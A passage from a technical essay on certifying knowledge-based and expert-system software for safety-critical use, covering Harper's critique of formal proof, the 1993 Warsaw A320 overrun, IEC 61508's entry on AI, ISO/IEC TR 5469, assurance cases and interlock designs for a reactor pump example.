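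An inconsistent knowledge base always contains a false statement, because contradictory statements cannot both be true. Not every false statement is dangerous, though. If the knowledge base had recorded 50 seconds for a valve that closes in 40, the engineer would have given the program a shorter deadline than necessary and the reactor would have been safe.

### Harper's argument

Harper's paper grew out of an email discussion among safety engineers, one of whom asked how anyone could apply formal proofs to intelligent systems. Harper thinks such proofs address the wrong part of the problem. His argument has five steps:

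1. A formal method gives engineers a language for describing a system, and rules for turning the description into a program without introducing errors.
2. Every such method starts from axioms that it takes as true. In system design, some of the axioms state how the system ought to behave.
3. A proof can therefore show that the program matches its description, but not that the described behaviour is right.
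4. Whether the behaviour is right depends on how the system and its surroundings affect each other, so the description relies on a theory about the world.
5. A theory about the world is a hypothesis. A test can refute it, but no number of successful tests can prove it.

Harper calls the first kind of work "design science" and the second "natural science", which he thinks researchers have neglected. As a crude measure of this, he counted the pages of a paper on specifying TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. About 20 pages covered the specification language and about five covered how aircraft avoid each other.

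He does not argue against building such systems. People accept airliner flight controls that use Newton's mechanics, even though physicists know it is less complete than Einstein's. He thinks engineers should stop demanding proof of a theory and instead decide how many serious attempts at refutation it must survive.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The last is also correct, but its importance depends on the theory. People have tested Newton's mechanics for three centuries and know where it fails, and airliners fly far below the speed of light. Rule 1 of the pump program fails when a coupling shears, and nobody had recorded that limit.

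### What is special about expert knowledge

An obvious reply to Harper is that all software has this problem, and Ladkin (1996) gives good grounds for it in an essay on computer-controlled aircraft. He argues that engineers can in principle prove that each document in a project implies the one above it, up to the requirements. But no firm test can establish that the requirements are complete, meaning that they exclude every unwanted behaviour. Engineers have only rules of thumb, such as writing the requirements in two different notations, trying to prove the two versions equivalent and filling any gaps they find. The only interesting exceptions he could think of were programs that calculate mathematical functions.

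Conventional programs also have a gap between their description of the world and the world itself, but the gap is wider for knowledge-based systems because much more of the program consists of theory, and people have tested that theory much less. A conventional valve controller relies on a few facts about pressure and flow that thousands of engineers use every day, whereas a diagnostic rule base may contain hundreds of generalisations that one person drew from her career.

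Those generalisations are also hard to refute. Rule 1 has a certainty factor of 0.7, so a case with two low readings and no gas does not contradict it. If the engineer treats 0.7 as a frequency, she would need about 40 cases with two low readings to distinguish a rule that is right 70% of the time from one that is right half the time. If both readings are low only once in five years, collecting those cases would take two centuries. No number of cases can refute the rule if she insists that 0.7 is a degree of support instead.

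Harper's standard that a rule should survive attempts at refutation is therefore reasonable, but it can only test rules that could be proved wrong. For example, a single counterexample would refute the rule "Low pressure and low current always mean gas or a broken drive".

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. The aircraft's braking logic was ordinary avionics, not a knowledge-based system, but it contained an if-then rule for determining when the aircraft had landed. Engineers disagreed about whether that rule was at fault.

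The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as their manual allowed. The tower reported a wind with a headwind component, but the aircraft touched down with an 18-knot tailwind, above its 10-knot limit.

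Three devices could slow the aircraft down. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift. They opened only if both main landing-gear legs were compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both legs were turning at a speed equivalent to at least 72 knots. The engines' thrust reversers worked only if both legs were compressed. The crew could not override either rule. The wheel brakes depended on wheel speed.

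| Time after first contact | Event | Distance along the 2,800 m runway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Right leg touches down | 770 m |
| 3 s | Nose wheel touches down | 1,028 m |
| 9 s | Left leg touches down; spoilers and reversers unlock | 1,525 m |
| 31 s | Aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 m |

The rule had two alternative conditions for deploying the spoilers. *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) shows by calculation that the light load on the wheels defeated both. At 149 knots the wings still carried 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes, leaving 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both legs takes 12.6 tonnes. Even with level wings, the aircraft would have had to slow to about 143 knots before both legs compressed. The light load, worn tyres and flooded runway also made the tyres slide on the water, so the wheels did not spin up.

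Harper sees no flaw in this design. He argues that uneven braking can make an aircraft veer off the side of the runway, which at high speed is as bad as running off the end, and that the crew could have taken off again. He concludes that waiting for the weight to settle was right and that the accident was caused from outside the system, mainly by an air traffic control error about the wind. This case is the basis for his claim that the environment limits how safe a system can be.

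The details do not support him well, and he says he relied partly on his memory of press reports. According to the Main Commission, only the spoilers and reversers required weight on both legs; the wheel brakes did not. His point about uneven braking therefore does not explain the rule for the spoilers, which would have pressed the aircraft onto its wheels and so supplied the weight the rule required. The commission agreed that the tower's wind data were late, but it blamed the crew's decisions first, because their own display showed the tailwind.

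Others thought the rule was at fault. The Independent's *Air landing systems may be flawed* reported preliminary findings that a design flaw was partly responsible. Ladkin had suggested a failure in the requirements. He reports that Peter Mellor, a software safety specialist, considered it a design fault, which engineers could have corrected in the software or by fitting a switch that needed less load. The final report named the design as a factor in the crew's actions and recommended that the manufacturer consider an emergency override.

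Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear, objected to Mellor that nobody can expect a system to cope with every misuse. His figures support both sides:

- The aircraft was 29 knots above its reference speed at a height of 50 feet. The rule worked up to about 23 knots above it.
- Lufthansa's manual allowed 20 knots, which left a margin of 3 knots in gusty weather. Airbus's own manual allowed 15.
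- If the crew had stayed within Lufthansa's limits for speed and tailwind, the aircraft would have stopped after about 2,225 m.
- If only the delay in braking had been absent, it would have stopped after about 2,745 m, just before the end of the runway.

Leyman gives 2,510 m for different logic, but his table shows that this figure also assumes that the tyres did not slide. The case against the rule is therefore weaker than he makes it sound, but it still holds, because a better rule was evidently possible. The larger A330 and A340 used a rule that one main leg and the nose wheel could satisfy. At Warsaw, those conditions were met six seconds and almost 500 m before the left leg touched down. Leyman had also heard informally that Airbus later changed the logic to remove some of the lift at touchdown while leaving the crew able to take off again.

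*What are requirements?*, a chapter on requirements engineering, makes the fault easier to locate by separating requirements, which people want to be true of the world, from domain properties, which are true anyway, and specifications, which describe the system. The requirement was roughly that the spoilers should open on the ground and stay shut in the air. The specification, written in terms of legs and wheels, matched this requirement only if a landed aircraft always compressed both legs or spun its wheels. At Warsaw, the aircraft did neither for nine seconds. A proof that the software met its specification would still have succeeded. The accident illustrates Harper's general argument about proof better than the specific point he used it to make.

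### Where false knowledge comes from

An expert will usually answer when an engineer asks how she makes a decision, even if she cannot fully explain it. An operator may say that she recognises gas by the crackling, when she also notices that the supply tank was refilled an hour ago. Rule 2 then records only part of her method. The engineer can check for this by giving her old cases without asking for reasons, and comparing her diagnoses with those her rules produce. A mismatch shows that the rules do not describe her judgement, but not which of the two is right. Asking her what would change her mind about a diagnosis also helps, because people who forget to mention exceptions can often recognise them.

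Sources can also conflict. An engineer who builds a landing adviser for the A320 would find one manual that allows 15 extra knots and another that allows 20, both from authoritative organisations. If she asks a pilot, he will probably give her the number from the manual he trained on. Averaging the two would give a limit that nobody has justified. She has to find out why the manuals differ. Until she does, the lower figure is safer for the braking logic, though not necessarily for an aircraft that meets windshear.

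Some knowledge becomes false when it is encoded as rules. Operators know that pressure is low "for this time of year", but the rule language requires a fixed threshold, so 4 bar becomes the limit in all seasons. The Warsaw rule similarly reduced a gradual event, the settling of an aircraft onto its wheels, to yes or no. A stricter notation can also be useful because it forces people to notice what they left vague. In a separate paper, Ladkin rewrote the crew manual's description of the A320's brakes as formal diagrams, which helped him identify ambiguities and omissions.

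Finally, an assumption can become false after the system is built. NASA's X-31 research aircraft crashed in California in January 1995 after ice blocked the tube that supplied airspeed data to its flight-control computer. According to Ladkin, the engineers had considered ice but decided not to heat the tube because they did not intend to fly the aircraft in icing conditions. The aircraft later flew in those conditions. The assumption was reasonable when the engineers made it, but it would stay true only if other people kept the aircraft out of icing conditions on every flight.

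The feed valve is the same kind of case. Along with the 20-second closing time, the engineer has to record its source, its date and the valve it describes, and link it to every rule and deadline that uses it. When the contractor replaces the motor, somebody can then look up what else has to change. Each entry takes more work this way, and the method fails if the contractor's report never reaches her. For a value this important, she could instead have the program time the valve at every routine closure and raise an alarm if it takes longer than 20 seconds.

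### Necessary, sufficient and no more

De-Grancey and Audouy found that to certify their airline crew assistant, they had to show that its knowledge base was "task-fitted", which they did not have to do for conventional software. They define a task-fitted knowledge base as one that contains what the intended function needs in the conditions where it will operate, and nothing else.

The last part of the definition matters because surplus knowledge takes work to check, can contribute to unexpected inferences, and slows the reasoner. Reasoners of this type reportedly perform poorly above about 1,000 statements, and even after heavy pruning the ontology had almost six times as many.

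The ontology's evaluation followed published guidance, used a debugging tool to look for errors, and measured the ontology's shape before and after pruning. Pruning reduced the longest chain of subclasses from eight levels to five and the number of paths from 2,256 to 127. It also reduced "tangledness", a measure of how often classes have more than one parent, from 0.40 to 0.10.

These figures show that the ontology became simpler, but not that the team kept the right 97 classes. Deleting the class for runway length by mistake might have slightly improved every one of these measures. De-Grancey and Audouy acknowledge that choosing the relevant concepts took a high level of expertise, which also made the result hard to assess. They could see that a shallower ontology gives simpler explanations, but found it hard to say what tangledness implied for the crew.

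The two halves of the definition need different tests. To check that a class is necessary, engineers can remove it and see whether any required answer changes. A computer can do this for 97 classes overnight. To check that the classes are sufficient, engineers need a list of questions that the assistant must be able to answer, such as whether a diversion airport's runway is long enough when wet. Somebody who knows about flying has to write that list, preferably somebody who did not choose the classes. If the list omits a question, any class needed only for that question will wrongly appear unnecessary in the first test, and engineers could delete it.

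### Bayesian networks

It is easier to say what would count as an error in a Bayesian network than in the pump's rules, because the network's probabilities stand for definite frequencies and the rules' certainty factors don't. Suppose maintenance records describe 500 pump stoppages, of which 20 involved gas and one a sheared coupling. Gas produces both low readings 80% of the time, and a sheared coupling always does. If nothing else produces them, stoppages with both low readings should include 16 with gas for every one with a sheared coupling, so the network gives gas a probability of 16/17, or 94%.

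That answer depends on a single broken coupling. One event in 500 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1.1%, or 5.5 couplings in 500. At that rate, the probability of gas would be only 74%. The calculation is exact with either rate, so checking the software would not show which rate is right. A missing arrow in the network could cause a larger error. If couplings on this type of pump shear mainly during cold starts and the network has no variable for temperature, its results will be least accurate on winter mornings.

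In his doctoral thesis at York, *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, Douthwaite (2018) considers which parts of a network deserve the most scrutiny. When he wrote, he knew of no published work on using Bayesian networks in directly safety-critical roles, although people had used them in medical diagnosis and autonomous vehicle navigation. He argues that existing software standards would miss many of the ways these networks can contribute to a hazard, so he derived a separate list of objectives for verification and validation. The objectives cover the data, the model's structure and probabilities, and the algorithms, technology and operation.

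He then ranks the variables in the network. A form of sensitivity analysis estimates how strongly each one influences the result, and a hazard analysis shows how severe the consequences of a wrong result would be. Developers have to meet more objectives for the critical variables and estimate their probabilities with greater statistical confidence. In the pump network, the rate of sheared couplings would rank high, because it affects the diagnosis and a wrong diagnosis can destroy the reactor. The owners would then know to look for coupling records from other plants before refining anything else.

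This is a sensible way to use limited effort, but the ranking comes from the network under examination, so it omits any variable that nobody included in the network. Douthwaite evaluated the method on one case study, a medical system that uses a well-known network for monitoring patients in intensive care. The case study indicates that engineers can apply the method, but finding out whether they find more errors with it than with an ordinary review would require a comparison between teams.

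### Rules taken from documents by a language model

An engineer who lacks time to interview experts may ask a language model to read the manuals and write the rules. This avoids the problem of experts who cannot explain what they know, but the other sources of error remain and the model adds its own errors.

Such a model has to deal with sources that contradict themselves, as the Warsaw report does. Its account of the flight says the wheel brakes depended on the wheels reaching a speed equivalent to 72 knots, but its description of the braking system says this condition does not apply to the brakes. It gives the excess speed at 50 feet as about 20 knots on one page and about 30 on another. The speeds it lists, 158.8 knots against a recommended 130, support the second figure. A model that retrieved the wrong page would produce a false rule and quote the sentence it came from, so the rule would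 pass any check that compares rules with their sources.

Testers need to measure how often a system's rules misrepresent the document they came from, and how often that document misrepresents the equipment. Reviewers with no technical knowledge can estimate the first rate by comparing the rules with the relevant passages. Estimating the second requires someone who knows the equipment, or measurements of it.

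Suppose a model extracts 2,000 rules and reviewers check 459 of them at random without finding a mistake. They can then claim, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the rules misrepresent their sources. Up to 19 rules could still be false, and one of them may concern the feed valve. If a diagnosis uses three rules and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 3% of such diagnoses will contain a false step. Random checking is adequate for rules whose failure would only be a nuisance, but reviewers should examine every rule that can affect a safety function. They could use a ranking like Douthwaite's to identify those rules.

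Checking the extracted rules does not reveal what the model left out. For example, the model may copy a valve's closing time correctly but omit the footnote saying that the figure applies only to warm oil. To estimate how often this happens, an engineer can list every rule and exception in a few chapters by hand before seeing the model's version, then count how many the model missed. The result applies only to that model and that kind of document. The rate for a well-written modern manual does not predict the rate for scanned tables from 1975, so the sample should include some of the worst pages.

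## What standards and certifiers demand

Suppose the owners of the pump program want it to close the feed valve as a SIL 3 safety function, and ask an independent assessor to approve it. She will probably ask first for documents that the developers should have written before they wrote any of the program's rules, and look at the rules later.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's account of conventional critical systems, the requirements state what the system has to do but not how. A hazard analysis examines how those requirements and the system's environment could together cause harm, such as an aircraft pitching down without a command. Safety specifications then set acceptable failure rates and call for defence in depth, for example by requiring that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers also define a "design basis", the worst conditions in its environment that the system has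 to cope with.

In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a chapter from a Norwegian university course, Lundteigen shows how developers turn a software requirement into a design that names specific equipment. Her example is "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure." In the architecture document, developers assign the measurement to an input module, the logic to a controller and the valve command to an output module. In the detailed design, they name the pressure transmitter, PT-101, and the node, rack, card and channel that receive its signal. After coding, testers work back up through the same levels, from single modules to the whole system.

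The assessor can try to trace the pump program in the same way. She can follow "Close the feed valve when cooling fails" to rule 3 and then to rule 1, which contains the number 0.7. She can't trace it further because the reason for that number is only in the memory of the engineer who chose it.

### Habit and principle

Developers of knowledge-based systems can close some of the gaps between what they produce and what assessors want by changing their habits, but other gaps are matters of principle and remain however carefully people work.

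| Demand | Conventional project | Typical knowledge-based project | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior specification | Requirements come before design | Developers revise a prototype until the expert is satisfied | Principle for the expert part of the task, habit for the rest |
| Traceability | Each part of the design leads back to a requirement | Rules have no recorded source | Mostly habit |
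| Coverage | Tests exercise every statement, branch and condition | Tests exercise the inference engine and an unknown share of the rules | Habit for the rules, principle for missing knowledge |
| Change control | Engineers analyse each change before they make it | Engineers edit rules whenever an answer looks wrong | Habit |
| Independent review | An outsider examines the work | The expert who supplied the rules approves them | Habit, unless experts are scarce |

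The gap in specification is the most serious. In *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, a February 2025 discussion on a system safety mailing list, one engineer notes that IEC 61508 assumes complete, correct and unambiguous requirements. He concludes that such standards do not apply to control systems that contain AI. His premise is fair, but his conclusion is too broad for the pump program, because the 65-second requirement is exact enough to test and prove when it is stated in terms of the program's readings.

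Traceability is easier to fix, because an engineer can record who supplied each rule and why. Some rules will still trace back only to someone's judgement. That can happen in conventional projects too, but there it is usually an exception that a reviewer can question, while in a diagnostic rule base it may apply to hundreds of rules.

At the highest levels, assessors ask for modified condition/decision coverage, which is stricter than making every rule fire. Testers have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Rule 1 has two conditions joined by "and", so it needs three tests: both readings low, only the pressure low, and only the current low. If the engineer had left the current out of the rule by mistake, the rule would wrongly fire in the test with only the pressure low, but the test with both readings low would miss the error.

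However, coverage tools normally measure program code, and an expert system shell treats rules as data. The shell's code might reach 100% coverage while running another customer's rules, so testers have to apply the criterion to the rules themselves. This takes at most 440 tests for 110 rules that each have three conditions joined by "and", which is a manageable number. Like rule coverage, the criterion cannot reveal a missing rule.

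### Why an ordinary shell breaks the coding rules

IEC 61508 also restricts how developers write safety software, and typical expert system shells break several of the restrictions. The first edition of Part 7, which describes the recommended techniques, advises against creating variables or objects while the program runs, because a compiler cannot check beforehand whether there will be enough memory for them (IEC, 2000). A forward-chaining engine creates new facts as it runs. The same edition allows recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, only if developers can predict how deep the calls will go, and backward chaining is naturally recursive.

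Manufacturers can be stricter still. Lundteigen reports that engineers may not use loops when they write safety functions in the structured text language for ABB's AC 800M industrial safety controller. This restriction affects forward-chaining engines because they are essentially loops.

For a small rule base, this gap again comes from habit. The three pump rules need no loop, because an engineer can write them as a few lines of arithmetic that always run in the order 1, 2, 3. This also removes the fault in which rule 3 runs too early and leaves the valve open. A base with hundreds of rules that chain in many different orders is harder to rewrite, and the assessor should know if it cannot have a fixed order.

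The developers could also argue that the shell is proven in use. IEC accepts this argument for a software component under conditions that include an unchanged specification, at least a year of service, a known pattern of demands and no safety-related failures. To claim fewer than one failure in 100,000 demands with 99.9% confidence, the developers need 690,000 operational runs, which a popular shell might reach. This evidence would support the engine in the kinds of use it has already had, but not the rules that users write for it.

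### Changes and reviewers

Lundteigen describes change management as a search for any reason not to make a change. Even a new threshold, or a transmitter with a different range, may require engineers to revisit the hazard assessment. By that standard, reducing rule 1's certainty factor from 0.7 to 0.65 is a serious change, because it kept the feed valve open in the earlier example. An engineer tuning a rule base might make several such changes in an afternoon. She could submit each one for analysis, but she would lose much of the speed that made a rule base attractive.

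An independent functional safety assessment has a similar problem of scale. According to Lundteigen, one or two people typically prepare for a few days, spend one or two days on interviews and documents, and check samples of the main documents. One assessment is compulsory before start-up, and others follow at intervals, perhaps every five years. At ten minutes per rule, reviewing a base of 570 rules would take one person 95 hours, or about twelve working days. The owners would have to either pay for a much longer assessment or limit the review to the rules that can affect the valve.

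A longer review helps only if the reviewer knows enough about pumps to question the rules. In some fields, the few qualified reviewers all trained together, so they can be independent of the project and still share the beliefs behind its rules, however the review is organised.

In the 1990s a European project called Safe-KBS tried to make knowledge-based systems certifiable. It worked on a life cycle and a certification method designed for them, with applications for aircrew, nuclear power and shipping, and it included simulated certifications. A simulation can show whether developers are able to produce the documents an assessor wants, and roughly at what cost. It is weaker evidence that a real authority would accept them, because nobody in the simulation has to answer for an accident.

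### The entry on artificial intelligence

Engineers sometimes say that none of this matters because IEC 61508 prohibits AI. The claim goes back to one line in part 3 of the standard, in a table of techniques for software architecture. The line reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a post by the chip manufacturer, gives its grades:

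| SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation for or against | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

"Not recommended" is the standard's most negative grade, but it does not prohibit a technique. Lundteigen explains it as strong advice against the technique and says developers who use it anyway should justify their choice. Developers also have to explain why they leave out a technique graded "highly recommended", the most positive grade.

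Judging by the neighbouring lines, the entry seems to be about whether a safety system should use AI to repair its own faults while it is running. It comes after retrying a failed operation and "graceful degradation", in which a system drops its less important functions to keep the vital ones, and before "dynamic reconfiguration", in which a system rearranges itself around a broken part. These are all ways to keep a system running after something has gone wrong.

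The description in part 7 mostly supports this reading. IEC gives the aim as reacting to possible hazards "in a very flexible way", and says AI could help forecast and correct faults and support maintenance and supervision. It is even somewhat enthusiastic, because developers might derive the rules directly from the specification and check them against it. A note then refers readers to the negative grades and to a warning that a safety system should normally discard faulty data, since it can correct only some errors properly. This objection would also apply to a repair mechanism that used no AI.

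The description was also aimed at rule-based AI. One of its two references is a 1989 textbook on expert systems. People now quote the line against neural networks, but it was written with programs like the pump's in mind, at a time when few people would have considered putting a neural network in a safety system.

### Whether it amounts to a ban

Lundteigen nevertheless writes that the current edition "does not permit" AI. Her reasons come from the properties that the standard wants software to have. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* counts 16 of them, including completeness, correctness and predictability. Lundteigen considers four that are hard to achieve with AI:

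- **Correct specification.** The training data specify a learned system only implicitly.
- **Freedom from design faults.** Nobody can review its code in the usual way.
- **Simplicity.** People cannot easily understand how it works.
- **Predictability.** It may behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete or its performance declines.

These are good reasons to keep most neural networks out of a SIL 3 function, but they do not depend on the line about fault correction. They apply unevenly to rule bases. The pump program has no training data, and a reviewer can read all three of its rules, but it lacks a full specification. A large rule base may be neither simple nor predictable.

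Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, draws much the same boundary but does not discuss the disputed line. He says that standard verification and validation techniques mostly work for software based on symbolic AI, the tradition that includes expert systems, but not for software based on machine learning. The techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle a "black box" whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Statistical testing could in theory replace them, but its use for safety software remains controversial. In *AI and safety*, a mailing list post, Ladkin (2018) had already argued that the way to deal with a neural network under the standard is to demonstrate something about it in its specific function, which assumes that the standard does not simply exclude AI.

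Another sign that no general ban was intended is that Part 7 cites a conference paper on using AI techniques to improve software safety. The paper is its reference for the "safety bag", an independent monitor that keeps a main computer from doing anything unsafe.

The best evidence for the opposing view is a remark in a later ISO and IEC report that some international standards explicitly forbid AI, though the report does not name them. An assessor could also argue that the pump program falls under the entry, since it supervises equipment and reacts to hazards. The owners would then have to justify using it at SIL 3. The stronger reading is wrong about what the standard says, but it probably persists because a cautious manufacturer may treat that burden as a ban.

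A new edition of IEC 61508 could settle the matter, but in 2022 KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* reported that the standard contained no usable information on AI and that the revision then under way would not add any. KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work. The committees have since begun reviewing the line on fault correction. Lundteigen's chapter, which cites guidance from 2026, still treats the 2010 edition as current.

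### Levels and classes in TR 5469

ISO and IEC addressed AI in a separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect safety and by how well existing standards can deal with the technology. The pump examples below are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Pump example |
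|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system; can decide automatically | The program closes the feed valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system; cannot decide automatically | The program only diagnoses faults in the safety system's gauges |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model drafts the rules that close the valve |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model drafts the rules for diagnosing the gauges |
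| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The program advises operators, which changes how often a separate shutdown device has to act |
| D | Isolated, so that it cannot affect the safety function | The program writes maintenance summaries on a separate computer |

The other scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover what those standards miss. For Class III, nobody knew of sufficient methods when the report came out in 2024, so Class III has no accepted route at levels A to C. At level D, existing standards apply to all three classes, because the isolation provides the protection.

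A readable rule base generally belongs in Class I. TR 5469 says that when engineers set a model's contents by hand, those contents probably reflect engineering knowledge, which the ordinary safety process can assess. It says this is often feasible for simple models such as linear functions and "logical calculi" (systems of formal logic). Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III, although the software libraries that run them can be in Class I.

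Whether people can check the rules matters more than how the rules originated. If a learning algorithm produces a model that engineers then analyse and verify, they can treat the result as Class I. That could include Pearce's rules for satellite faults, and rules that a language model extracts from manuals, provided that engineers check them. It could not include a language model that answers operators' questions directly, because nobody can verify its weights in this way. If an assessor placed such a model in Class III, it would have no accepted route even as an adviser at level C, whereas a rule base giving the same advice would have one.

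Class I indicates which procedure applies to a system, but the system may still fail it. The reasoning also assumes that the safety process will examine the engineer's knowledge, while a process designed for conventional software may check only whether the code matches the documents. The report warns that decision trees, usually considered easy to explain, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications. The same is likely true of rule bases. Three rules belong in Class I without much argument, but with 570 rules the developers would have to show that somebody still understands them.

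### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin criticises TR 5469's description of how an AI system works. In the wording he quotes, a "model" contains knowledge and an "algorithm" queries it to produce, for example, a prediction. He calls the model an oracle for its subject. This description suits a program that combines a general logic engine with knowledge of a particular field, such as the prover inside EHDM, which Rushby used to check Bellman and Walter's rules. It would also suit the pump program, where the rule base would be the model and the inference engine would be the algorithm.

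His counterexample is NASA's NF-15B, a modified fighter whose flight controls included a neural network. Unlike the harmless query software in the quoted description, the network helped produce commands for the control surfaces, and a wrong command from the controller could cause harm directly.

The published text avoids much of this objection because its wording differs from the version Ladkin quotes. It divides an AI system into a model and its parameters and puts most of the knowledge in the parameters. A neural network's weights are parameters, and the network can use them to compute commands as well as predictions. But Ladkin is still right that the report does not adequately cover adaptive controllers, for a different reason. At levels A to C, the classification allows only systems that finish learning during development. A controller that continues to learn in flight fits only level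 D, where it cannot affect safety. A version of the pump program that adjusted its own certainty factors during operation would have the same problem.

Ladkin proposes describing such models by three other properties. A model is precise if the questions it answers have definite answers in the real world, accurate if it gives those answers, and traceable if it can produce reasoning that justifies them. The pump program is fairly precise, since the pump either contains gas or does not. It can trace its reasoning back as far as rule 1, but it is inaccurate when the coupling shears. These three properties are more useful to an assessor than the single word "explainable" because they distinguish a clear chain of reasoning from a correct answer.

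TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, so nobody can formally comply with it. Ladkin notes that courts may still treat it as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done. ISO and IEC have been developing it into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and Lundteigen describes work towards a formal standard as in progress. A specification can set requirements that an assessor can check a system against. For the pump's owners, the most important question will be whether TS 22440 leaves hand-written rules under the existing standards.

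### Aviation and nuclear power

Each industry has its own rules for safety software. Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists DO-178C for avionics, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61508 for industrial process plants, among others. These standards apply to code because of what it does, so an airborne expert system must meet DO-178C even if its developers call it AI.

The newer aviation documents concentrate on machine learning. They include the 2024 guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the joint standard that SAE and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, have been preparing as ARP6983 and ED-324. Developers of symbolic systems are left with the older rules, which is reasonable for software that people can read and analyse. But the older rules do not require anyone to check whether expert knowledge is true. De-Grancey and Audouy had to work out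 for themselves what it meant for their airline assistant's ontology to be "task-fitted".

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has published a report on what it calls AI-modulated systems. Its topics include the difficulty of tracing design intent, unusual cases that testing may miss, the use of monitors to limit what the AI can do, and principles for justifying data. The concerns about data fit systems that learn, but the other three topics also apply to a rule base. For example, the pump program's rules record the engineer's decisions but not her intentions.

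Definitions of AI add to the uncertainty about which rules cover symbolic systems. The IET, a British engineering institution, follows the UK government in defining AI as machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, "especially when the machines learn from data". An expert system meets the first part of this definition but not the second. Owners of such a system should ask early which rules their regulator intends to apply, because the answer determines what evidence they have to collect.

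### Arguing the case for safety

Standards like IEC 61508 mostly prescribe techniques. With an assurance case, developers can choose their own, as long as the evidence supports their argument. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, takes this approach. It specifies what the case must cover but not how to argue it, and warns that conforming to it does not guarantee a safe vehicle. TR 5469 also suggests an assurance case for presenting the overall argument for accepting an AI system.

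For the pump's valve function, the top claim is that it misses at most one cooling failure in 2,000. The owners could support this with three further claims:

1. When cooling fails, pressure and current both read low.
2. When both read low, the program commands the valve to close within 65 seconds.
3. The valve then closes within 20 seconds.

A proof supports the second claim, and timing the valve at every routine closure supports the third. The first claim is about the plant, so no analysis of the software can establish it. If the owners allow an exception to it in one out of 5,000 cooling failures, they need about 23,000 successful random trials to support it at 99% confidence. The assurance case does not make this testing easier, but it shows that the first claim is the hard one to support, which a checklist of coding rules and coverage figures could have hidden.

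A reviewer might then observe that a pump with a seized bearing draws more current than usual. Pressure falls, current rises, and the valve stays open. This refutes the first claim as stated, and the owners have to find another way to detect a seized pump. The reviewer might have thought of seized bearings while reading the rules, but the argument contained a plain statement about the plant that she could dispute.

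The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them want them to succeed. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe. A persuasive writer can make a weak argument look complete, whereas a developer who has to follow prescribed techniques must at least carry them out.

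Bloomfield and Rushby propose that reviewers be made to look for defeaters. This is the right kind of remedy, but it works only if the owners give someone the time to look and the authority to delay the project. The prescribed techniques are still useful too. An assessor can easily check whether the developers tested every condition and controlled every change, and if they did neither, she has little reason to trust their account of how cooling fails.

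The assurance case still has one considerable advantage for a knowledge-based system. Unlike a list of programming techniques, it requires the developers to defend their knowledge of the world as a separate claim. The pump's owners would do best to follow the standard for the engine and the valve logic, and to argue openly for every statement about the plant that the reactor depends on.

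## Designs that limit how far the system must be trusted

Arguing openly for every statement about the plant is a lot of work. The pump's owners can shorten the argument by making the reactor's safety depend on something simpler than the program. Practitioners were already recommending this in 2000. For readers who had to build AI into a safety-critical system straight away, Harper passed on advice that four engineers, Ladkin among them, had worked out between them in the email discussion:

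1. Redesign the system so that it does not need the AI component.
2. If the customer will not allow that, isolate the component or interlock it with conventional ones, guided by a hazard analysis of the whole system.
3. If no reasonable interlock exists, withdraw from the project.

The first step may be easier than it seems, since Rushby and Crow's BASIC version of the manoeuvring-unit program suggests that some expert systems need no AI at all. The third step is hard for a company that has signed a contract. Harper therefore quotes Ladkin's reading of the British Computer Society's code of practice, that engineers need not accept a contract to do something impossible and must tell the customer that it is impossible. Ladkin thought such a customer should be unable to find a safety analyst if all analysts follow their codes. That condition is doubtful, because one less scrupulous firm is enough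 to keep the project going.

### Three designs for one reactor

Suppose the owners extend the pump program so that it also chooses how fast to feed the reactor. Too much feed overheats the reactor, and a temperature of 180 °C wrecks it. The public still tolerates a wrecked reactor no more than once in 10,000 years. If the program controls the valve and nothing else protects the reactor, the owners must show that the program's rules alone are enough to meet that limit.

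The owners could limit the program to giving advice. It displays a feed rate, and an operator compares this with the gauges and the plant's written limits before setting the valve. The safety claim then depends on her rejecting dangerous advice more reliably than a person can. If the program recommends a dangerous rate once a year, the claim holds only if she follows such advice no more than once in 10,000 times, and experiments on how people respond to wrong advice give no reason to expect that. Limiting the program to advice may be enough where a mistake does little harm or somebody has time to check the advice. Harper thought symbolic AI might be acceptable in secondary roles such as medical diagnosis, because its knowledge can represent safety and risk explicitly, so people can look for the causes of an unsafe decision.

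An interlock is a simple device that blocks a dangerous action whatever the rest of the system does. On the reactor, it could work like this:

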